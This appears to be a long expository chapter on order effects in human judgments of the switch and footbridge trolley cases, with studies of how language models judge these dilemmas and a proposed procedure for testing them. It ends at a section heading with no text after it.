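In a computer model of reflective equilibrium, the modeller decides how readily an agent gives up a verdict to fit a tidier theory. To find out what people do, researchers ask the same person to judge both the switch and the footbridge, and vary which case comes first. If people want to treat similar cases alike, their second verdict should move towards their first. People who judge the footbridge first do become less willing to turn the trolley, but those who judge the switch first become hardly any more willing to push the man.

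### Judging one case after the other

In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) presented several series of dilemmas in two opposite orders. One series contained the switch, the footbridge, and a case in which pressing a button makes the trolley jump onto a bridge and run over one person. Another combined the switch with two medical cases, in which someone could save five dying people by scanning a healthy person's brain or removing his organs, either of which would kill him. They found that order affected responses in the trolley series but had no major effect in the others.

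In *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) reanalysed these results case by case. In the medical series too, people agreed less with turning the trolley if they had judged the other cases first. Their average rating was 1.5 instead of 2.9, on a scale from −5 to +5. Order did not detectably change the verdicts on the push or the two medical cases.

Later experiments compared the switch with the footbridge directly. *An Experimental Investigation of Emotions and Reasoning in the Trolley Problem* (Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 2008) asked whether each act was morally acceptable. In *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* (Wiegmann and Waldmann, 2014), 172 people rated whether someone should act, with three people in danger instead of five. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), 1,418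 people with graduate degrees, 497 of them in philosophy, each judged the switch and either the push or a trapdoor case.

| Experiment | Measure | Switch, judged first | Switch, judged second | Footbridge, judged first | Footbridge, judged second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanteri and colleagues | Share who call the act acceptable | 94% | 78% | 46% | 48% |
| Wiegmann and Waldmann | 1 (certainly should not act) to 6 (certainly should) | 4.40 | 3.51 | 2.40 | 2.45 |
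| Schwitzgebel and Cushman | 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad) | 3.2 | 4.2 (after the push or the trapdoor) | 5.5 | 5.2 |

In Wiegmann and Waldmann's data, the switch scored an average of 2.00 points higher than the footbridge when only people's first answers are compared. People who started with the switch had almost the same gap between their two answers, 1.95 points. Starting with the footbridge brought the two verdicts closer, narrowing the gap by nearly half, to 1.11 points.

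The footbridge verdict can shift a little, however. In the largest experiment, people judged the push slightly less harshly after the switch (*d* = 0.18), and the trapdoor's average rating fell from 4.8 to between 4.5 and 4.3 (*d* = 0.31 for the lowest rating). An experiment of Wiegmann and Waldmann's size would usually miss an effect as small as the one for the push. Ratings of the switch still moved much more (*d* = 0.62).

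The order in which people judge the cases can even reverse the majority verdict on the switch, if the cases between it and the push are similar enough. Wiegmann and colleagues gave 50 people a chain of five cases. Some began with the push and went through a trapdoor case and two other variants to the switch, and the rest saw the cases in the opposite order. The push received the same average rating in both orders, 2.16 out of 6. The switch averaged 4.08 among people who began with it and 2.68 among people who ended with it.

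The individual answers explain the difference. Of the 25 people who began with the push, 20 rejected it, and only three of those 20 approved of the switch when they reached it. Of the 25 who began with the switch, 17 approved, but 11 of those 17 disapproved of the push when they reached it. People were therefore more likely to keep an initial "no" through the whole chain than an initial "yes". With only 25 people in each group, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

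### Philosophers, reflection and the choice of a principle

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects of about the same size in philosophers and other academics, even though many philosophers know these cases well. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the trolley problem, or a stable opinion about it, were no more resistant. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the study's two cases alike when the switch came first and 56% when it came second.

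Across all participants, the corresponding figures for the push and the switch were 24% and 45%. So even in the order that favours merging, most people kept these two verdicts apart.

Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others. The instructions and delay did not reduce the order effect, but they made people less likely to rate the two cases alike (39%, compared with 54% of the others). These participants also judged the push and the trapdoor slightly more harshly. If careful thought led people to judge by the number of lives saved, we would expect the opposite.

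But a minute or two of thought during a survey is a weak test of careful reflection. Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends the usual methods of ethics against sceptics who draw on such findings. Still, the experiments show that knowing the literature is not enough to remove the effect.

The order of the cases may also influence which principles philosophers accept. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) asked participants who had judged the cases whether using a death as a means is worse than causing one as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of philosophers who had seen the switch first said yes, compared with 46% of those who had seen the push first. When the researchers also arranged a second pair of cases, about moral luck, to encourage either different verdicts or equal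 ones, the figures were 70% and 28% respectively.

Schwitzgebel concludes that some philosophers were choosing principles to justify verdicts they had already reached. A reader objected that looking for the principles behind our judgments is the proper way to do ethics, and reflective equilibrium does require something like it. Schwitzgebel replied that the problem is what influenced the judgments. Philosophers would not accept the order of questions in a questionnaire as a reason to believe in double effect.

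The effect on principles did not recur in 2015, when 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect after seeing the switch first and 62% after seeing it second. In the same study, 60% of non-philosophers who had judged the push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who had judged the trapdoor, even though the doctrine treats the two acts alike because both use the man's death as a means. Perhaps the push made people want a principle to explain their stronger disapproval, and double effect was the one available.

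The order of the cases might have affected the philosophical debate too. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Otsuka wonders whether philosophers accept turning the trolley in the loop case because Thomson introduced it alongside the switch. He once showed students the footbridge case and then a case that combines the loop with a bridge. In a show of hands, most of those who voted rejected both acts, but there was no comparison group. In a preliminary look at published papers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman saw no strong relationship between the order in which authors present the cases and the views they defend.

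### Why the effect runs mainly one way

A desire for consistency alone doesn't explain why people's verdicts on the switch case change so much more than their verdicts on the footbridge case, since changing either verdict would make the two match equally well.

Wiegmann and Waldmann attribute the difference to the causal structure of the cases. In the switch case, the rescue and the death lie on separate branches, so we can think about either without the other. In the footbridge case, they lie on a single chain. We can think about the push and the death without the rescue, but we can't trace how the push leads to the rescue without including the death.

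When people judge the footbridge case first, they focus on the path from the act to the death. The switch case has a matching path, so they notice the killing there too and approve of the act less. When they judge the switch case first, they focus on the path from the act to the rescue. In the footbridge case that path includes a death, so nothing transfers. The theory also requires that people normally judge the two cases differently, since otherwise their judgments would have little room to change.

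Wiegmann and Waldmann tested this with a reversed push, in which someone can shove three people off the track, but the trolley then runs on and kills a man further down. The death therefore results from the rescue. Judging this case first raised the average rating of the switch from 4.28 to 4.69, although the evidence for this was weak (*p* = 0.07). Neither the reversed push nor the ordinary push detectably affected the rating of the other, even though both involve shoving people and their ratings were more than two points apart.

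The one-way effect also appeared in stories about a fire, a shark and poisonous fumes. When the agent could save 1,000 people, ratings of the push rose to near the middle of the scale, but still only the ratings of the switch changed with the order of the cases. So the effect does not arise just because moderate ratings have more room to move than extreme ones.

Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, found a similar pattern between two questions about everyday harms. Order affected people's answers about how much punishment an act deserved, but not about how wrong it was. They suggest that punishment is the more ambiguous question. This fits the idea that ambiguous judgments are easier to influence, but it doesn't test the theory of causal paths. The trapdoor result is a problem for that theory because the trapdoor case has the same single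 chain as the push, yet people judged it less harshly after the switch.

Wiegmann and colleagues had earlier suggested that people feel more need to justify a prohibition than a permission. Someone who forbids the push may think "you must not kill an innocent person", and then notice that this principle also rules out turning the trolley. But a person who permits turning the trolley may not have formulated any principle that could apply to the push. They also considered an emotional explanation, that the horror of pushing is too strong for an earlier verdict to shift. Their experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations.

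In 2016 the psychologists Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell proposed a broader account, which they called deontological coherence. On this account, people think about moral questions in terms of rights and duties, and settle on the combination of beliefs and verdicts that fits together best. A duty can support a verdict, but someone who leans towards a verdict may also come to see the duties and facts in a way that supports it.

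A simplified example, which is not their own model, shows how this could apply to the two cases. Consider three beliefs:

1. It is wrong to push the man.
2. It is permissible to turn the trolley.
3. The two cases are alike in every relevant respect.

Nobody can consistently hold all three beliefs. Suppose a person gives up the belief they are least reluctant to abandon, and their reluctance is 5 for the first belief, 3 for the second and 4 for the third. They will give up the second belief and forbid both acts. If their reluctance to abandon the third belief is only 2, they will keep the two verdicts apart. If it is instead the first belief that has a reluctance of 2, they will permit both acts.

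The order of the cases could change how hard each belief is to give up. Someone who condemns the push before judging the switch can easily reject the switch too. But someone who has already approved of the switch still finds the push horrifying, and may prefer to believe that the cases differ. This explanation fits the experiments, but it could fit almost any result if we decided afterwards how hard each belief was to give up. To test it, researchers would have to measure how firmly people held each belief before they saw the second case.

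### Judging both cases together

In the order experiments, people judge one case before they see the next. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, At Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017) presented the two cases together. Participants who considered them together favoured a principle that rejects action in both.

People became more consistent when they saw both cases at once, mainly by giving up the more popular verdict. Thomson's 2008 argument about self-sacrifice led to the same pair of verdicts.

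Participants still cared about the number of lives. In further studies, Barak-Corren and colleagues required people to choose between two harmful acts. The participants preferred the act that saved more lives, even though they found it more aversive.

The earlier scoring helps explain how both results could hold. Suppose someone must either turn a trolley, saving lives worth *B*₁, or push a man, saving lives worth *B*₂. The scores are *B*₁ − *K* for turning and *B*₂ − *K* − *P* for pushing. The weight against killing, *K*, is in both scores and cancels out, so pushing scores higher if *B*₂ − *B*₁ is greater than *P*. When doing nothing is also an option, *K* may be large enough to rule out both acts. A person who rejects both acts when free to refuse could therefore still choose the one that saves more lives when forced to choose.

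Barak-Corren and colleagues also suggest that judging cases together may polarise moral judgment. If some people come to forbid both acts and others to permit both, the group becomes more divided even though each person becomes more consistent. A learner that averaged their answers could then adopt a moderate position that few of them hold.

### Whether this is moral reasoning

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar see the wish to treat like cases alike as a source of moral progress. In what they call consistency reasoning, a person notices that they have judged two cases differently, finds no morally relevant difference between them, and revises the verdict that is harder to defend. They think this has helped people reject racism and the subordination of women. They cite studies of order effects in trolley cases, including those by Petrinovich and O'Neill and by Schwitzgebel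 and Cushman, as evidence that people change their moral opinions this way.

Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, reply that none of these experiments studied consistency reasoning. A change in the second verdict doesn't show what produced it. The causal-model theory is one alternative explanation, and another group of psychologists attributes the effect to how people update their beliefs on new evidence. Rehren and Blunden also doubt that results about trolleys carry over to beliefs about equality, and they consider the effects too small to explain large changes of opinion. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases changed the average rating of the switch case by half a point on a seven-point scale.

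Their point about causes is convincing. Most of the experiments recorded only verdicts, so we don't know how many people changed their answer because they thought the cases were alike. The objection about size is less convincing, since the 2015 experiment found a difference of a whole point, and in the five-case chain most people's verdict on the switch changed from approval to disapproval. Still, a change within one session may not last long enough to count as moral progress.

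The one-way pattern doesn't refute Campbell and Kumar. If people are more confident that pushing is wrong than that switching is permissible, someone who reasons about consistency could well give up the verdict on switching. The effect of reflection is harder for Campbell and Kumar to use as evidence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told some participants to think about arguments and variants, and those participants were less likely to give both cases the same rating. They may have reasoned well and found a difference that mattered to them, but then consistency reasoning would support keeping the verdicts apart.

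Campbell and Kumar also don't claim that consistency reasoning always improves moral beliefs. They expect improvement when people have learned more accurate facts about others, such as how much a group suffers from discrimination, and when institutions help them reason together. In the trolley cases, the story gives everyone all the facts, so people who revise a verdict have learned nothing new about the world. Even on Campbell and Kumar's view, then, we have no special reason to think the revision is an improvement.

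### When a comparison drives verdicts apart

Judging a related case can also make people treat two cases less alike. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (Troop and Lagnado, 2025) reports five studies in which 1,023 participants, nearly all without legal training, decided pairs of life-or-death legal cases in different orders.

The first study found a familiar order effect. Participants decided whether a patient who wanted to die could lawfully end his life in a hospital so that his organs could go to others. One patient had multiple sclerosis and the other had depression. Participants granted the request of the patient with multiple sclerosis 62% of the time when they judged his case first, but only 39% of the time when they judged it after the depression case. Most refused the request of the patient with depression in either order.

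The second study used two versions of a nineteenth-century case about shipwrecked sailors who kill and eat a companion. In one version, the crew agree to draw lots and the captain loses. In the other, the captain and mate secretly decide to kill the apprentice. People who had just judged the drawing of lots judged the killing of the apprentice more harshly. They rated the reasonableness of the sailors' defence at 36.2 out of 100, compared with 51.5 among people who judged the apprentice's case first. Guilty verdicts rose from 71% to 82%, although the evidence for this was weaker. Views of the captain's case hardly changed with the order.

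A wish to give similar answers would have made people more lenient about the apprentice. The comparison may instead have made people notice that his case lacked a fair procedure and the victim's agreement. Troop and Lagnado think that theories based on what a case makes people notice fit their results better than theories based on consistency. But when they tried to make the relevant information more noticeable by other means, the effect did not appear, so the explanation remains incomplete.

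People were also poor judges of whether they had been consistent on principle. In the second study, 88% said that courts should decide each case on its own merits rather than treat similar cases the same, but 63% gave the same verdict in both cases.

### Why the direction is not evidence

In most of the trolley experiments, people who become more consistent move towards forbidding both acts. Someone might take this as support for forbidding both, because if people give up the switch verdict when the two conflict, the verdict against pushing may be better founded.

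That would follow only if people held their more reliable verdicts more firmly. They may hold the verdict against pushing firmly because they recoil from muscular force, and Greene's argument gives a reason to discount that part of their response. Or they may have overlooked the killing in the switch case until they considered the footbridge case, and the change would then be an improvement. The change in ratings would be the same under either explanation.

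Consistency can also lead people towards pushing. As Lanteri and colleagues recount, the philosopher Peter Unger gave students a series of options between doing nothing and killing one person to save five. The students concluded that letting one person die to save two was better than doing nothing, and that killing one to save five was better still. Consistent preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* must prefer *A* to *C*. To be consistent, the students therefore had to prefer killing one to doing nothing.

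*Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* reports a test of Unger's claim with both lay people and moral philosophers. Adding irrelevant options to the footbridge case raised the ratings for pushing the man. So people can become less willing to turn the trolley, or more willing to push, depending on which other cases or options they see.

Schwitzgebel thought that telling philosophers about order effects might make their answers more stable, but that they could also settle on a stable answer that was wrong. The same risk applies to a learner whose designers ask people to reconcile their verdicts before recording them. The designers would have to decide which case to show first, and in the five-case experiment the case shown first determined whether most people approved of turning the trolley.

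## Testing trained models for merged or separate verdicts

Researchers can give a trained model the switch and footbridge cases, as they do with people, and see whether its verdicts differ. A model's answers are harder to interpret than a person's because the training data of large language models almost certainly includes both cases and the usual verdicts on them.

Early experiments with small networks avoided this problem. In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini described neural networks that learned to classify moral cases. In one version, Jack or Jill killed someone or allowed someone to die in each case. The network received the description phrase by phrase, and training adjusted its connections until a single output unit gave 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. Guarini could then test it on cases that were not in its training data.

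Guarini asked whether such networks support particularism, a family of views sceptical about moral principles. He concluded that particularists may underestimate the importance of some principles, although the networks seem to support particularism because nobody gives them a principle to follow. He also considered how people test and revise a classification by comparing a case with a contrasting one.

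Guarini trained his networks only on cases he chose. A language model that approves of the switch and rejects the push could have learned a moral distinction, or it could be repeating an answer from its training data.

### Four OpenAI models on both cases

In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl asked whether models become more utilitarian, meaning more willing to do whatever produces the most good overall, as they get better at reasoning. They put both cases to two OpenAI models. GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever in 42% of its answers and never approved of pushing the man. The reasoning model o1-mini, which works through a problem before it answers, approved of pulling the lever in 99% of its answers and of pushing the man in 40%.

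Their prompt named the trolley problem without describing it, and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment with four models and varied the wording. One version described the story in full. Another asked whether the act was morally permissible instead of whether the user should do it. The table gives the percentage of 100 answers that approved of the act, with the percentage that refused or gave no clear answer in brackets.

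| Model | Case | Named, "Should I?" | Described, "Should I?" | Named, "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Switch | 14 (69) | 100 | 99 |
| | Footbridge | 0 (3) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Switch | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Footbridge | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | Switch | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Footbridge | 2 (86) | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | Switch | 86 (14) | 94 (6) | 97 (2) |
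| | Footbridge | 5 (55) | 43 (30) | 9 (3) |

When the prompt described the story, all four models approved of the switch almost every time, but their answers about the push differed. The gap in approval between the two cases was 100 percentage points for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, 51 for o3 and 29 for o3-mini. In the two large surveys of people, the gaps were 78 and 30 points. Of the four models, o3-mini came closest to merging the verdicts, because it usually approved of the push as well.

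This is weak evidence that reasoning leads to merging. The two reasoning models approved of the push more often when the prompt described it, but OpenAI also trained them differently from the other two. When asked whether the push was permissible, GPT-4o-mini approved of it far more often than either reasoning model. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

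### How refusals and wording can mislead

With the original prompt, GPT-4o approved of the switch in 14% of its answers and of the push in none. It rejected the switch in only 17%, and in the rest it refused to answer or did not commit itself. The low approval rates therefore don't show that it merged the verdicts by forbidding both acts. When the prompt described the story, it approved of the switch every time. Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the request for advice, not to a moral objection.

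Refusals can also decide whether a model appears to merge the verdicts or keep them apart. When the prompt described the push, o3 approved in 43% of its answers, disapproved in 27% and refused in 30%. If we count the refusals as disapproval, 57% of its answers reject the push, and its majority verdicts on the two cases differ. If we leave the refusals out, 61% of the remaining answers approve (43 of 70), and the majority verdicts are the same.

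Researchers have dealt with refusals in several ways. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, repeated the question up to ten times until they got a usable answer. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* used a follow-up message asking ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet to choose one of the options. Others count a refusal as a decision to do nothing. Each method may suit its purpose, but the resulting approval rates are not comparable. Some refusals have nothing to do with the dilemma. In 28 of its answers to Pfeffer and colleagues, o1-mini treated the footbridge question as a real crisis and referred the user to mental health services.

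The wording of the question affected GPT-4o-mini the most. Its answers approved of the push 7% of the time when the question was "Should I?" and 92% of the time when the question was whether pushing is permissible. The two results are consistent, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. But a researcher who asked only "Should I?" would report that the model keeps the verdicts apart, while the permissibility question alone would suggest that it merges them.

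GPT-4o-mini also seems to have a bias towards "yes" in the switch case. When Himmelreich asked whether one should *not* pull the lever, and explained that "yes" meant leaving it alone, the model still answered yes 91% of the time. o3-mini always changed to "no", and o3 did so 89% of the time. This bias can't fully explain GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, because it usually answered no when asked whether to push.

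Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even labeling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" changed models' answers. GPT-4o's approval of the switch fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, although Himmelreich used the same prompt and the same version of the model both times. A change in OpenAI's safety filters is one possible explanation.

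### Whether other models keep the verdicts apart

Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, tested ten small and medium-sized models: Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3n E4B, Mistral Small 24B, Mistral Nemo, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 3.5 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Nemotron Nano 9B and Command-R 7B. All ten pulled the lever in more than 90% of runs. Nine declined to push the man in more than half of the runs, even when the prompt told them to prioritize reducing the number of people harmed. They were even less willing to throw someone out of a lifeboat or cut up a healthy patient for organs.

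Singh and colleagues counted refusals as inaction, which could make a model seem to object to pushing. But nine of the models refused less than 2.6% of all prompts, so refusals probably explain little of the result for them. The exception was GPT-OSS 20B, which refused 19%.

They think safety training is responsible, because it teaches models to avoid producing text that resembles direct harm. If so, a model could reject the push without having learned to distinguish means from side effects. This explanation is plausible, but they did not compare the models with versions that had no safety training. A model that had learned the distinction from people's verdicts would also reject the push and the transplant.

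Requiring a model to choose from a list of actions, as *CORDA* did, may have made the models look more decisive than they are. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, gave one of the same models 31 versions of the switch case and classified its written responses. Every version set five lives against one, but the switching mechanism or the identities of the people varied. The model recommended intervening in 19 responses, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite recommendation in 11.

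The loop case gives more information about which rule a model might be following. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 moral questions to five models, with their reasoning turned on and with it off or at its lowest setting, which Madur calls instant mode. These were the majority verdicts from three answers in instant mode:

| Model | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
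|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| GPT-5.5 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 matched a rule against using someone's death as a means. Those from Gemini 3 Flash matched a rule that counts lives. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 gave the three verdicts that Thomson defended in 1985. Their explanations for rejecting the push cited a principle against using people merely as means, but that principle would also count against turning the trolley in the usual version of the loop. As with people, the reason a model gives may not be the rule that predicts its verdicts.

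*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) treats the contrast between the lever and the footbridge as the clearest evidence that models reproduce the structure of human moral judgment. That contrast is not enough on its own. Four of Madur's models permitted the switch and rejected the push but split evenly over the loop, so they can't all have been following the same rule.

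### What reasoning changes

Madur's comparison tests the effect of reasoning better than the comparison of OpenAI's models does, because each model had the same weights with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on changed the majority verdict on 1% of the questions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. The models changed the ethical theory they named in support of their answer more often, on 9% to 19% of the questions.

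Reasoning seemed to bring the models closer together where they had disagreed. On the 21 questions that divided them in instant mode, including the loop and the footbridge, an average of 5.4 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed, compared with 6.7 with reasoning on. The evidence is modest, and the result would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons Madur made. Some of the change may also come from selecting questions on which the models had disagreed, since we should expect somewhat more agreement on those the second time even if reasoning has no effect. Likewise, with reasoning on, a model dissented on four of the 79 questions on which they had all agreed.

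The amount of reasoning also varied, from an average of 33 tokens (words or parts of words) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. The effect on Claude might have been small because Claude did so little reasoning.

Whether a model reasons before or after choosing can affect the kind of reasons it gives. Samway and colleagues gave several dozen models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car that must hit one of two groups. The models tended to give deontological reasons, such as protecting the vulnerable, when they reasoned before choosing, and consequentialist reasons, such as saving more people, when they chose first and explained afterwards. None of the dilemmas involved pushing anyone, but the finding is another reason not to infer a model's rule from its explanations.

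### Order, discussion and the preference for inaction

People judge the switch differently if they have just judged the footbridge. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) studied a related weakness in Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. They simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas, half from everyday life and half about risks an AI agent might face. In each conversation, a user gave one reason for an action and one reason against it.

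Reversing the order of the reasons changed the models' judgments in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. When the user gave the reasons in separate messages, the models leaned towards the more recent one. When both came in a single message, order made no significant difference on average. This effect differs from the one in people, but it means someone who argues with a model about whether the trolley cases are alike may get a different answer by leaving one argument until last.

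Discussion among models can move their verdicts towards permitting harm. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested Llama 3.3 70B, QwQ, Qwen3 32B, Qwen2.5 32B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4.1. Each model rated moral dilemmas alone, and then copies of it discussed them in pairs or threes over six rounds. In personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to save five, discussion raised the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 80% (coefficient 0.594; e^0.594 ≈ 1.81). Ratings of impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch, did not change significantly.

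Discussion therefore probably narrows the gap by making the push more acceptable, whereas people who judge both cases usually narrow it by no longer approving of the switch. But the personal dilemmas differ from the impersonal ones in many ways, so the experiment doesn't show which feature came to matter less. Groups of people also become more willing to sacrifice one person for many, but apparently for a different reason. Earlier research found that they become more sensitive to consequences, while Keshmirian and colleagues found that groups of models became either less sensitive to moral norms or more impartial between strangers and people close to them.

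A preference for doing nothing could instead make a model forbid both acts. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on dilemmas that set a moral rule against a better outcome. According to a preprint of the paper, the models endorsed inaction more often than a representative sample of 285 Americans did. In a second study with 490 people, the models other than GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", even when rewording the question reversed what "no" meant. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted in more realistic dilemmas, where people showed neither.

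*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) poses two questions about each of 218 situations to separate a preference for inaction from a preference about the outcome. For example, in one version of a situation, a friend is waiting for your word to put down a badly injured deer. In the other, the friend is about to do it and you can intervene. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer yes to "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" and no to "Will you stop your friend?" Someone who answers no to both lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second. Lee and colleagues call this pattern omission bias.

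The share of double "no" answers was 55% for Gemma 3 12B, 49% for Llama 3.1 8B, 45% for GPT-4o-mini, 30% for Gemma 3 27B, 27% for Qwen3.5 9B, 17% for Qwen3.5 27B, 11% for Llama 3.1 70B and 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the larger model had the lower share. These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because the researchers selected situations that divided a panel of simulated philosophers. Gemini 2.0 Flash also answered "yes" to both questions 23% of the time, so its low share of double "no" answers does not simply reflect greater consistency.

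Lee and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias. When a model had to state a moral principle before answering, it gave fewer double "no" answers and more consistent ones, but also more double "yes" answers. Asking it to imagine the opposite version of the situation increased double "no" answers. A prompt that tells a model to think about a parallel case can therefore make it less consistent.

Refusing to intervene in both versions of a question can reflect a principle rather than a bias. Someone who thinks that doing harm is worse than allowing it could refuse to turn a trolley onto one person, and also refuse to stop somebody else from turning it. The paired questions show that a model favours inaction in both versions, but not whether it has a good reason to.

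### A procedure for testing a model

A better test would combine the strengths of these studies. It would use unfamiliar stories, because a model may know the standard verdicts on trolleys, and it would vary one feature at a time. For example, suppose poisonous gas is flowing through a duct towards five people:

| | Death as side effect | Death as means |
|---|---|---|
| No personal force | A button closes the duct but also opens a hatch under a man, who falls to his death | A button opens the hatch, and the man's body blocks the duct |
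| Personal force | The agent runs to a valve that closes the duct and knocks a man off a walkway to his death | The agent pushes the man off the walkway, and his body blocks the duct |

All four deaths involve a new threat, so its presence can't explain a difference between the verdicts. Another version, in which the agent pushes the man with a pole, would test force without contact.

The test could then proceed as follows:

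1. **Write many stories with the same structure.** A single story may have some peculiarity that affects the answers. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) describes how to produce stories from a causal template. GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish means from side effects when it wrote both versions together, so the researchers had it write them separately. People should still check the results.
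2. **Check that the model understands each story.** Ask it who will die and whether the plan would work if the man were absent.
3. **Ask in several ways.** The questions should include whether the act is permissible, whether it is required and whether the agent should do it, with the options in both orders and "yes" sometimes standing for inaction. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used three question forms, two option orders and ten repetitions, or 60 answers for each version of a scenario.
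4. **Record refusals separately.** Report how many answers approve, disapprove, refuse or remain undecided, before calculating any approval rate.
5. **Test for a preference for inaction.** Include versions in which someone else is about to act and the agent can stop them.
6. **Judge the cases separately and together.** Start a new conversation for each case, then put both cases in one conversation, in each order. This would be a direct counterpart to the experiments on people.
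7. **Repeat the test on another day.** Mix the versions together each time, so that a change in the company's filters affects all of them equally.

The first round of separate judgments needs 9,600 answers, 60 for each of the four versions of 40 stories. More answers per version would measure the model's verdict on each story more precisely, but showing that a pattern is general requires more stories.

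It is important to vary features instead of just comparing verdicts, because a model can agree with people about familiar cases but respond differently to the features that distinguish them. Sauter and Schirmer found evidence of this when they tested 22 models and surveyed 132 people on 20 of their scenarios. GPT-4o-mini matched people's verdict on 65% of the original scenarios, but when a detail changed, its shifts correlated only weakly to moderately with people's (0.28 to 0.50). OpenHermes 2.5 matched just 35% of the verdicts, yet its shifts correlated more strongly with people's for two of the three kinds of detail (0.52 and 0.61).

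To find out what training for consistency does, researchers should run the whole test before and after it. They also need a control copy that gets the same amount of training without the pressure to be consistent. Let *G* be the approval rate for harm as a side effect minus the rate for harm as a means. The effect of the consistency training on the gap is

(*G* after − *G* before) in the trained copy − (*G* after − *G* before) in the control copy.

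Suppose *G* falls from 70 to 30 points in the trained copy and from 70 to 62 in the control. The consistency training then accounts for 32 points of the 40-point fall. Researchers should also report the two approval rates, because the gap shrinks if the model starts to permit harm as a means or if it starts to forbid harm as a side effect. The training examples should leave out the trolley cases and the new stories, or the model might simply learn the verdicts in them.

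### Telling a learned distinction from a memorised answer

The results below are invented. Four models give identical verdicts on the famous cases, but not on the new stories. Each figure is the percentage of clear answers in favor of the act.

| Model | Famous switch | Famous footbridge | New: side effect, no force | New: means, no force | New: side effect, force | New: means, force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
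| A | 95 | 10 | 90 | 25 | 88 | 20 |
| B | 95 | 10 | 90 | 75 | 87 | 15 |
| C | 95 | 10 | 90 | 88 | 20 | 15 |
| D | 95 | 10 | 72 | 70 | 71 | 69 |

Model A has learned to lower its approval when a death is used as a means. Making the death a means lowers its approval by 65 points without force and by 68 with it. Model B lowers its approval mainly when the death is a means and force is also used, as many people do. Making the death a means lowers its approval by 15 points without force and by 72 with it. Model C has learned to lower its approval when force is used, whatever the role of the death.

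Model D separates the famous cases by 85 points but hardly separates the new ones. It has probably memorised the standard verdicts. It may instead have learned a distinction that it fails to recognise in unfamiliar stories, which the comprehension questions should reveal. If it correctly explains that one plan needs the man's body and another does not, but still treats the two plans alike, its answer to the footbridge case did not come from that distinction.

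Another check is to alter the famous case so that the famous answer no longer makes sense, for example by having the agent push a large sack of sand off the footbridge instead of a man. Nobody dies, so a model that still answers no is responding to the familiar wording. Madur acknowledges that memorised answers may explain why the five models agreed so well on the easier questions. The risk of memorisation is smaller for the loop case, where philosophers and the public are more divided, but a model can still memorise one side of a debate.

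### Why these tests do not isolate simplicity

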